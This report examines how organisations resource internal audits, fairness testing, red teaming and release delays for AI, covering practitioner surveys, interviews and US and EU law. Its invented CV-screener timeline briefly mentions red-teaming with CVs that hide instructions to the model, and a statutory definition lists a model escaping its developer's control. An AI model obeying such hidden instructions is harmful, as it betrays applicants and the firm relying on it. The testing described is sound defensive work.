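# Internal Audits, Fairness Testing, Red Teaming and Release Delays: How Organisations Carry Out Costly Responsible AI Work

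## The four practices and why one person cannot carry them out alone

Responsible AI means building, using and governing artificial intelligence so that it meets stated ethical and social standards, such as fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. A common reference in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its core concepts are human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability. The wording is politically contested. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and the agency is now revising the text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in 2026 to help multinational companies deal with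 harmful effects early.

An employee can do some responsible AI work alone, such as keeping private data out of a chatbot. Four practices take far more than one person: auditing a system internally, testing it for unfair treatment of groups, attacking it to find weaknesses, and delaying its release.

### What each practice involves

In an internal audit, employees check one of their organisation's systems, or how the organisation governs its systems, against standards the organisation has declared. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure in which a dedicated audit team works with the product team and management during development and before launch. The auditors start with the company's principles, its design records and direct access to the system. Outside auditors often see only a system's outputs, because companies protect models and training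 data as trade secrets. Each stage of the internal audit produces documents that together form a report, which managers can use to change the product or abandon it.

A fairness test measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men. The tester needs the system, a set of cases for it to judge, and a record of which group each case belongs to. The test produces a set of rates, such as how often the system recommends applicants from each group. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, uses the term more broadly to include finding the source of a bias and reducing it. In the older studies, model developers usually did the testing, often after a public incident. Studies since 2023 describe more specialists with established procedures.

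Red teaming began in the military, where one group plays the enemy to test a plan. In AI, an assigned team tries to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before others find them. NIST's glossary entry on *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled setting and together with the developers. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do the work and that they look for discriminatory outputs, among other flaws. To do this, they need access to the system and some idea of who might misuse it or be harmed by it. The team then hands over a record of the failures and how it produced them. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against using the name for all AI testing, since red teaming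 is only one phase of it.

A release delay is a decision to postpone a planned release, limit it to fewer customers or functions, or cancel it because of what testing or review has shown. The people with authority over the launch weigh the findings of the audit, the fairness test and the red team against the commercial reasons to go ahead.

### Why cost and approval go together

All four are high-resource collective practices, which need staff, tools, time and the agreement of several teams or senior managers. A low-resource individual practice, by contrast, is one that a single employee can take up without special approval. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a study of product managers, who set a product team's priorities and prepare the product for release.

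One low-effort example of responsible AI work is reading a language model's terms of service to learn what happens to the data that users enter. That might take a product manager an afternoon, and it delays nobody else's work. A fairness test of the same product requires someone to obtain suitable cases with reliable group information, someone with statistical training to choose the measures, and engineers to run the test during weeks that are probably already scheduled for other work.

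Most of that expense comes before the first result. A second test costs less because the data, tools and skills are already there. The person who controls the budget must therefore agree to spend money before there is anything to show for it, and the managers of several teams must each release people. This is why start-up cost and the need for approval tend to occur together.

High resource needs and the need for collective action do not always go together. Smith and colleagues put ethics training and methods for explaining a model's outputs in the high-resource group because the employer normally has to provide the specialised training, although one person can use them. Delaying a release takes hardly any equipment or preparation, but one employee cannot do it without approval because it leads to lost sales and broken promises to customers. Smith and colleagues name delayed shipment as a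 collective action, but their survey did not ask about it, so its classification rests more on this kind of reasoning than on data.

### Who does what

| Role | Part in the work | Usual limit when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Sets policy, budgets and major deadlines; answers for the organisation as a whole | Depends on others for technical findings |
| Product manager | Sets the product team's priorities and prepares the release | Works within deadlines and policies from above |
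| Engineer | Builds, tests and repairs the system | Has little control over the schedule |
| Responsible AI specialist | Advises teams and designs tests for fairness, transparency or safety | Can recommend changes but seldom order them |
| Internal auditor | Checks the system against declared standards | Cannot make managers act on the report |
| Outside assessor | Examines the system from outside the organisation | Sees only what the company opens up |

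NIST recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it, but companies often don't do this. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it, and found that engineers and product managers did red teaming in addition to in-house and outsourced red teamers. According to the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, start-ups have particular trouble because they lack dedicated teams and are often struggling to survive.

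### Where one person gets stuck

A capable specialist with good data could run a small fairness test alone, but it is harder to get the data and then persuade anyone to act on the result. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to these workers, but the workers lacked the authority to require changes before a launch and the money for new datasets, fresh labelling or staff to run an evaluation. Some tried to persuade product teams to cover these expenses from project budgets.

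The specialists' work was made harder by teams who often came to them after training a model and shortly before launch, when acting on a serious recommendation meant rushing or missing the deadline. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they needed to persuade teams; one intern had three bosses in three months. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company and later left it. He had realised that he would have to tell teams to stop a launch without the seniority to make that decision or any protection if things went wrong.

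These accounts come from people who were willing to talk. Many others whom the researchers approached declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The accounts are consistent with the wider literature, in which more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. However, most of the reviewed studies also relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. They are good evidence of which obstacles practitioners face, but much weaker evidence of how much any one obstacle matters.

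Even when the work is finished, the organisation may not act on it. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out.

### Policies without practice

Decoupling is sociologists' term for the gap between an organisation's stated policies and what its staff do. It comes in two forms. In policy-practice decoupling, a company requires a fairness test for every product, but nobody runs it. In means-ends decoupling, staff run the test, but it has little bearing on how the product treats people. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify the model. Ren and colleagues see the same danger in red teaming, where teams can put their effort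 into completing a procedure and leave real risks undiscovered.

Recent business surveys suggest that responsible AI policies have spread faster than full practice. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites Stanford University's annual report, the AI Index 2026, which found that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon cites another figure from the same report, an average score of 2.3 on a four-level maturity scale. At level 2 a company is still working its practices into the organisation, and at level 3 all the necessary ones are in place. The figures do not show bad faith, because a company that adopted its policy last year may simply need more time.

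Recoupling means bringing daily practice back into line with the stated policy. Research on organisations finds that this usually takes either outside pressure, such as regulation or public scrutiny, or commitment from senior management. Individuals can achieve a little of it. One product manager told Smith and colleagues about an internal tool in which teams record each dataset's source and licence terms. Keeping these records is a small step, but once the company expects every team to use the tool, compliance staff can check them.

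Ethics washing, a narrower idea than decoupling, means promoting an ethical image without changing practice. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes the result as ethics that serves a company's reputation while product plans and release cycles still shape decisions. Publishing principles is not ethics washing if staff then follow them, and not every gap between principles and practice comes from pretence. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" for cases where real oversight loses influence as competition speeds up. His evidence on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft comes from governance documents, public statements and published reports, which show only part of how managers reached their decisions.

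*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a 2026 paper on responsible AI as situated practice, objects to the idea of a gap between principles and practice. It argues that people work out what responsibility means as they build, rather than applying principles that were complete when the project started. This is true of fairness, which stays vague until a team has to choose a measure. The argument is less persuasive when a company has promised a particular test and has not run it.

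### An invented example: a CV-screening assistant

In this invented example, a firm that sells recruitment software is building an assistant to screen CVs. The assistant reads a CV and a job description, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100, and recommends "interview" or "do not interview". A recruiter at the customer's company makes the final choice. The firm has promised the product to its first customers in 26 weeks, in time for their main hiring season.

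The assistant runs on a larger developer's language model, which the firm pays to use over the internet. The firm's engineers write the model's instructions and build the software around it, but they cannot inspect its training data or alter the model. Many product teams are in this position. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists the roles in AI work, notes that bought-in technology can be opaque and that the supplier may tolerate different risks from the buyer.

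The product team has one product manager and five engineers. The firm's only responsible AI specialist serves all its products, and its internal auditor reports to an executive outside the product team.

| Weeks | State of the product | What enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Design | The internal audit opens. Executives agree which findings would stop the launch, and the specialist plans the fairness test |
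| 4–11 | First version under construction | The auditor collects design records while the team assembles test CVs |
| 12–15 | First version can score CVs | The fairness test begins; the team repeats it after every major change |
| 16–21 | Nearly complete, with the recruiter's screens | The red team attacks it, for example with CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model |
| 22–23 | Repairs | The auditor completes the report |
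| 24 | Candidate for release | Executives decide whether to release, limit, delay or cancel |
| 26 | Promised launch | Customers start using the assistant if the decision allows it |

The firm has 13 weeks to repair a fault that the fairness test finds in week 13, but only five to repair one that the red team finds in week 21. If the fault is in the bought model, the firm cannot retrain that model. The engineers can rewrite the instructions or add checks around the model, and the firm can look for another supplier. If none of that works in time, only the executives can move the release date.

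## Getting leadership, policy and incentives behind the work

In the recruitment firm, the specialist depends on the product manager and the executives from the first week, before there is anything to show them. To learn what leads managers and executives to commit staff and time, researchers have surveyed product teams and interviewed the employees who try to get the work done. *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) reported early results from the study that became *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which examines the question quantitatively.

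### What product staff report doing

The team interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, most of them in the United States. Just under half of the survey respondents were product managers. Another 24% worked in product marketing, and the rest included designers and engineers. Only a fifth worked in IT. Respondents ticked the responsible AI practices they carried out when using generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

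| Practice | Share of respondents | Approximate number of people | Group in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | 142 | Low-resource |
| Responsible AI training | 42.6% | 129 | High-resource |
| Asking about the data or model | 38.3% | 116 | Low-resource |
| Transparency work, such as documentation | 30.7% | 93 | Low-resource |
| Methods for explaining outputs | 30.4% | 92 | High-resource |
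| Fairness testing | 30.0% | 91 | High-resource |
| Audits | 25.4% | 77 | High-resource |
| Red teaming | 14.2% | 43 | High-resource |
| No action | 19.8% | 60 | – |

The two ends of the table fit the idea that cost and the need for approval hold people back, but the middle fits less well. Training came second even though it is in the high-resource group, perhaps because an employer that has paid for a course can put everyone through it. Fairness testing was almost exactly as common as transparency work, which is supposed to be much easier.

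The figures for audits and red teaming probably overstate how many companies formally do either. The questionnaire asks about actions "when using gen AI tools" without defining them. A marketing manager who spent an hour checking a chatbot's answers could tick "audits", and so could someone at a company with a dedicated audit team and a written report for every product.

The survey did not cover release delays, but the interviews offer a hint about them. Smith and colleagues asked every interviewee for specific actions, and nearly all the actions they named were small, such as checking whether the companies and web addresses in a model's answer existed. The researchers suggest that product managers may rarely have occasion to take bolder steps, or may not feel they have the power to do so.

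### Leadership, principles, policy and incentives

Respondents also reported which of four conditions their organisation had: leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI, a set of principles, a policy on the use of generative AI, and clear incentives to use it responsibly. Only 19% reported clear incentives.

For each practice, Smith and colleagues then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome differ between people with and without some condition. They adjusted for company size and industry. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the practice was more common where the condition was present.

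| Condition | Odds ratios across the practices | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 to 4.42 | Significant for all eight practices |
| Principles | 1.83 to 7.06 | Lowest for data privacy, highest for training |
| Policy | 2.20 to 14.44 | Lowest for audits, highest for red teaming |
| Clear incentives | 1.87 to 4.14 where significant | Not significant for data privacy or transparency work |

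The link between policy and red teaming stands out. This may be because red teamers try to make a company's system misbehave, which can look like misconduct unless a policy authorises it in writing.

However, policy was most weakly linked to audits, which are a high-resource practice. This goes against the study's general conclusion that low-resource individual practices depend less on organisational conditions than high-resource collective ones do. The wording of the question may explain this. A two-page document telling staff which chatbots they may use counts as a policy that informs the use of generative AI, but it would be unlikely to prompt an audit.

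Smith and colleagues' inference that product managers can protect data and document their work without any reward for it also calls for caution. They base it on finding that incentives made no significant difference to either practice, but only about 58 people in the sample reported clear incentives. Both ratios were 1.55, which still leans towards a positive link, and a larger survey might well find a significant one.

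### Why 14.44 does not mean fourteen times more likely

The study describes these ratios as increases in likelihood, so a policy appears to make red teaming 14.44 times more likely. This overstates the difference, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and they grow faster than the chance itself unless the event is rare.

Suppose that 5% of product staff do red teaming at companies without a policy. The calculation then runs as follows:

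- The odds without a policy are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053.
- Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 0.76 with a policy.
- Turning those odds back into a probability gives 0.76 ÷ 1.76, or about 43%.

Red teaming would therefore be about 8.6 times as common with a policy as without one. If the rate without a policy were 10%, the same odds ratio would give a rate of 62% with one, which is only 6.2 times as high.

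The 5% starting share is an assumption. Ignoring the adjustments for size and industry, it matches the survey's overall rate of 14.2% if about a quarter of respondents worked under a policy. If half did, the starting share would have to be about 2.4%, rising to about 26% with a policy. For audits, the difference is modest on any assumption. With an odds ratio of 2.20, a starting share of 20% rises to 35%.

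### How much weight the survey can bear

Only about 43 people in the survey did red teaming. The regression used them to estimate the role of several organisational conditions while also adjusting for company size and for industry, for which the questionnaire offered 15 categories. With so few cases, a handful of different answers could change the ratio of 14.44 considerably. The published table marks significance with asterisks and gives no confidence intervals, but at the significance level reported for this ratio, a 95% interval could be as wide as roughly 3 to 70. It is fairly safe to say that red teaming and policies go together, but 14.44 is too imprecise to use in a business case.

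All the survey answers also came from the same people at one time. Someone who does red teaming is more likely than a colleague in marketing to know that a policy exists, which would create a link between policies and red teaming in the data even if the policy had no effect. A company may also write its policy after its engineers have begun red teaming, or a customer may ask for both. Managers therefore cannot tell from the survey whether adopting a policy leads to more red teaming.

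It is also unclear what the ratios compare. Smith and colleagues describe the baseline as respondents with none of the four conditions, but their table also has a separate row for that group, and a group cannot be measured against itself. They may have compared everyone with the people who answered "I don't know", or they may have run a separate regression for each condition. If they ran separate regressions, the ratio for policy would also include some of the effect of committed leaders and written principles, since companies with one of these often have the others.

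The division into high-resource and low-resource practices raises a similar doubt. The paper presents the division after the regression results, so the researchers may not have decided on it beforehand. If they grouped the practices after seeing which had higher ratios, their choice would account for part of the contrast between the groups. The paper also places training and explanation methods in the high-resource group, which is debatable and adds to the doubt.

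Google funded the research and sells generative AI, so it has an interest in how people see the responsible use of such products. There is little sign that this softened the findings. They include complaints from several product managers that model developers disclose too little about their training data for anyone to judge the risks, which is unflattering to Google.

### Promotions depend on launches

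Interviews can show how a condition such as an incentive works from day to day, though they cannot measure how strongly it is linked to responsible AI work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers, policy staff and six product managers, and all of them did some responsible AI work. Eleven did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some of these volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

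Ali and colleagues found much the same in 2022. Besides their interviews, they spent about 40 hours observing public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Many of the ethics workers they met described companies that make decisions based on a few headline measures, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by how much they contribute to those measures. One intern's job was to show that slowing users down for safety would lose the company less money than leaving the product alone. He saw no evidence that strong while there, so pursuing more engagement remained the default.

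A product manager told Smith and colleagues in an interview that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". He was worried about colleagues releasing AI products that nobody had audited or tracked, but he also wanted his own promotion. In the survey, people who complained of a lack of incentives rated business pressure as a bigger obstacle than others did (4.03 against 3.43 on a five-point scale).

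This agreement is stronger evidence than the number of interviews suggests. Ethics workers have a motive to blame product managers for ignoring their advice, so their account alone might be one-sided. But the product managers describe the same pull towards launching, several years later and about a newer kind of AI.

Companies can reward responsible AI work. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies made good documentation part of some employees' performance targets, and those employees kept producing it even though the work was tedious. Targets for fairness or safety are harder to choose. Some of the people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading measures were more dangerous than having none. Ali and colleagues heard of engineers who, when offered a fairness toolkit, simply asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer, and an engineer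 who is given an arbitrary pass mark may stop thinking about the problem once the model passes.

### Each team thinks another has it in hand

Psychologists call it diffused responsibility when each person in a group does less because others seem able to act. This is a serious risk for work that needs several teams. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that he trusted others to have already approved the tool, because a product had to go through so many teams and so much bureaucracy before reaching the market. Product managers may be especially prone to this because they work between many specialised groups.

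The phrase "guardrails, not gatekeepers" describes how the product managers in this study saw their role. As guardrails, they would keep the work on course without choosing its goal or deciding when to stop, and they relied on other teams to alert them to ethical problems. Earlier studies had described product managers as gatekeepers, who decide whether a product goes ahead, largely because engineers and designers saw them that way.

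The ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues, by contrast, thought product managers held the power because they controlled the time and resources for a launch. If both groups are describing their companies accurately, a product can launch while the ethics worker is waiting for the product manager to act and the product manager is waiting for the ethics worker to object.

The same study suggests how far apart the groups can be. The researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew personally at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. Six replies prove little about the industry, but a team cannot influence the decisions of product managers who have never heard of it. A director at another large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues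 rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

When one of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed raised algorithmic fairness, the response was also "Whose job is this?" Fourteen of the 26 interviewees worked on responsible AI without a team. Several said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their seniority, so a junior employee with the same evidence might have been ignored.

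Clearer instructions would help, though the survey evidence on how many people lack them is shaky. Smith and colleagues report that 76.6% of respondents named uncertainty about what responsible use looks like as a challenge, but 27.4% ticked "none" in the same list. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so either some people ticked both boxes or one of the figures is wrong. The interviews support the general point better, since product managers repeatedly said they did not know what to test for, or why.

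### Commitment without staff or time

Leaders can express commitment without acting on it, and the survey question on leadership measured only expressed commitment. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that there must have been some support at the top or her team would not exist. But to be effective, the team also needed managers to make reviews compulsory early in development. A former engineer at a large technology company said that sometimes no vice president would speak up for the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

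The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues shows how widely people report this. The reviewers found 161 studies by searching the main computer science databases and several from other disciplines, and by following citations. Of these, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. The recurring complaint was that responsible AI teams had too few people, particularly designers and policy specialists, while companies assigned their engineers to building the core model. Teams often had to fit their tests into product teams' timetables and budgets, and some had time for only a superficial check for bias.

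Under such conditions, practitioners in several of the reviewed studies feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises because they had no time to do them properly. Some of their colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose projects with better resources. Those who stayed often took on tasks well beyond their roles, which the review links to burnout.

The large number of studies does not make the findings certain. The review's 161 studies include the work by Rakova and colleagues, so the review does not independently confirm that work. About 130 of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most concern older kinds of machine learning, and the search ended in August 2025. Most importantly, with so few controlled experiments, the literature cannot show how much more testing a company gets for a given increase in staff or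 a change in its promotion rules. A large company could find out fairly cheaply by introducing a new performance measure in a randomly chosen half of its product teams a year before the other half.

There are signs of improvement. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more dedicated roles, compulsory checklists and steering committees than earlier ones do. A few people told Ali and colleagues that their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment marked a product as a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve it. The people who described this arrangement mostly liked it, calling it "checks and balances" that would catch problems others might miss, since not everyone in the company had the necessary skills yet. But even the newer studies in Deng and colleagues' review report far more staff for core AI development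 than for responsible AI.

### Persuading managers to pay

Employees without authority have to persuade others, and the interviews contain much practical advice on how to do it. One researcher told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She learned each team's jargon and offered to help it build a better product, a goal everyone could support. Another ethics worker found out who had influence in a team before presenting his results and made sure those people attended.

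Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees told their managers that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than repairing the product and the company's reputation afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out. According to Deng and colleagues, requests from customers are persuasive because the benefit is immediate. In two of the studies they reviewed, work on explaining models gained support once managers saw that customers wanted more transparent systems. Practitioners also pointed to existing and expected laws.

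These arguments have drawbacks. If fairness testing is worthwhile only because it protects revenue, a manager can reasonably drop it when the figures suggest that it doesn't. Many practitioners in the reviewed studies said that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. A product-quality argument also works badly when the right decision is to leave AI out of a feature altogether, and several people described such cases to Ali and colleagues.

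Product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that a company's principles can help employees who want more time for testing. These employees can point to a commitment the company has already made, rather than having to prove again that the issue matters. One interviewee described how this goes wrong when a company lists transparency among its principles and then someone asks why it is building on a closed model whose workings nobody outside the developer can inspect. In his experience, the people who wrote such principles were often not experts.

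### The risk to the person who objects

Someone who finds a serious problem shortly before a launch may have to tell a powerful colleague to stop. One former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it was a risky thing." The company's process did not require such a step, so she had to appeal to senior managers personally.

The researchers' own difficulties also suggest this. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews. Several of their interviewees described stress related to the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after most of the interviews, though the researchers do not claim that they left because of responsible AI work.

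Many participants told Ali and colleagues that people from marginalised backgrounds were more exposed to these pressures. One woman of colour said that the people most invested in the work had often faced discrimination themselves, and that she often felt she had to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

Neither interview study can show how often employers punish people for objecting, because those with the worst experiences may be the most eager to talk or the most afraid to. The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests a milder and more general reluctance to speak up. Discomfort about raising issues averaged 3.13 out of 5 among people who complained of a lack of incentives and 2.79 among the rest, a real but small gap. Even mild reluctance matters to a company that wants to hear about problems, because an employee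 who is unsure about a test result can easily decide to say nothing.

Rakova and colleagues raised the problem at a machine learning conference workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at different levels to be able to veto a system, with safeguards such as whistleblower protection. They also saw that such measures depend on one another. For example, an open meeting where staff can question the company's values is of little use if they expect to suffer for speaking up.

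### What to secure before the work starts

Anyone asked to lead a fairness test or a red team should settle five things before accepting. Nobody has tested the five together, but each addresses an obstacle that people in these studies describe. Together, they turn a manager's stated support into commitments the manager can be held to.

The work needs a named owner who can assign staff. In the recruitment firm, the executive in charge of the product should own the result. The responsible AI specialist is the obvious candidate, but she cannot order the engineers to do anything. She should be responsible for designing the tests. Deng and colleagues recommend making responsibility explicit in this way and setting a route for passing concerns upwards. The owner's name belongs in the project plan, where the product manager and the engineers will see it.

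The budget should be separate from the product team's, or the team will spend the money when development runs over. It has to cover the test CVs, the labelling, any outside red teamers and repairs. Staff time is easier to defend when it is given as a number. If one engineer works on the fairness test in weeks 12–15, two support the red team in weeks 16–21, and two make repairs in weeks 22–23, that comes to 100 working days. The five engineers have 650 working days in total before the launch, so this commits about 15% of their time. An executive who thinks that is too much should say so in week 1.

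The schedule must also show those days as work that has to finish before other work can start. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that consultations went well when they happened early in the design. If the slot is just before the launch, a team that is running late will use it up first. If building the CV assistant takes two weeks longer than planned, the product manager should have to ask the owner before shortening the tests, and the owner should record the answer.

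An incentive belongs in the product manager's performance review, which could cover whether the tests ran as planned and whether the team repaired each serious fault or gave a written reason for leaving it. The review should not reward a low number of faults, since the easiest way to achieve that is to look less carefully. Adding these criteria will probably change very little if the manager's bonus still depends entirely on launching in week 26.

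Organisations have to set up protection for people who object before anyone needs it. At the recruitment firm, an engineer who disagrees with the product manager could go to the internal auditor, who already reports to an executive outside the product team. The auditor would record the objection, its date and the response in the audit file. The person whose launch is at stake should have no part in the engineer's next performance review or in redundancy decisions. This gives the engineer a safe way to be heard, but the power to stop the release needs a separate rule.

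## Outside pressure: laws, regulators and public exposure

A late launch gives managers a reason to drop commitments they made voluntarily. They can less easily drop a legal duty or a promise to fix a fault that newspapers have already reported, which is why research on organisations treats outside pressure as one of the two usual routes to recoupling.

Regulation seems to raise awareness of responsible AI, but awareness doesn't guarantee testing. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and many attributed this to EU law, especially its privacy regulation, the GDPR. A few of the studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise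 to do it, so the testing stayed improvised.

### What the law compels in December 2026

Newer laws deal with AI directly, but they differ greatly in whom they cover and how much of the costly work they require.

| Law | Who must comply | Which of the four practices it compels | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | None directly; large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it | $1 million per violation |
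| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 | As in California | A yearly audit by an outside firm | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | The models' developers | Red teaming | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
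| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly the companies that sell the systems | Checks for bias, and an assessment before release | As above, but the lower of the two for small companies |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | A yearly fairness test by an outside auditor | $500, then up to $1,500 for each later violation |

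The three state laws address catastrophic risk, not unequal treatment, so they do not cover a hiring tool that rejects thousands of qualified women. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

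### State laws for the largest developers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. A California State Assembly analysis described the new bill's approach as "very light-touch". The law applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these companies must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents, and that the law also extends protection for whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

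Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought New York's law closer to California's and reduced the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how they use outside assessors. They must also publish a summary of their assessments by the time of each release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

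Both states make it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, but neither prescribes a particular test or requires a developer to hold back a model that performs badly. This directly addresses policy-practice decoupling, because developers can now be fined for breaking promises that were previously not binding.

It also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises to delay any model its red team can use for weapons work risks a penalty if it releases one anyway, while a promise to "consider" the red team's findings is hard to break. Developers can also change their frameworks, provided they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

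Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 and made it the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The state's House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from January 2028, to hire an auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. This access could come close to that of an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer, but the developer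 may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and receive a clean report. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor hoping for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

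The most useful part of the report may be the compulsory assessment of internal controls. An outsider will have to record whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the rules and given them the authority to do so. Ethics workers complained of lacking that kind of authority.

Illinois also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and must normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. The protection covers warnings about catastrophic danger and violations of the Act, so an engineer who finds that a CV-screening tool disadvantages older applicants would need to rely on other law.

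### The European Union's two sets of rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the only law in the table that explicitly requires red teaming. The requirement applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough for their faults to cause harm across the EU market. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later.

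A second set of rules covers high-risk systems, including those that employers use to select job applicants. A company that sells such a system must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. Before release, it must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the company does this itself, so the assessment is in effect a compulsory internal audit. The company cannot lawfully sell a system that fails, so this requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a compulsory release delay.

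None of this binds the sellers of hiring tools yet. The rules were due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had to prove they met requirements nobody had yet spelled out.

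If the recruitment firm sells its assistant in the EU, these rules will apply to it. They may also help the firm learn more about the language model it buys, which it cannot inspect. The amended Act requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the firm needs to comply. A small firm negotiating with a very large developer may still not get much, but it will have a legal reason to ask.

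### New York City's hiring law as a test case

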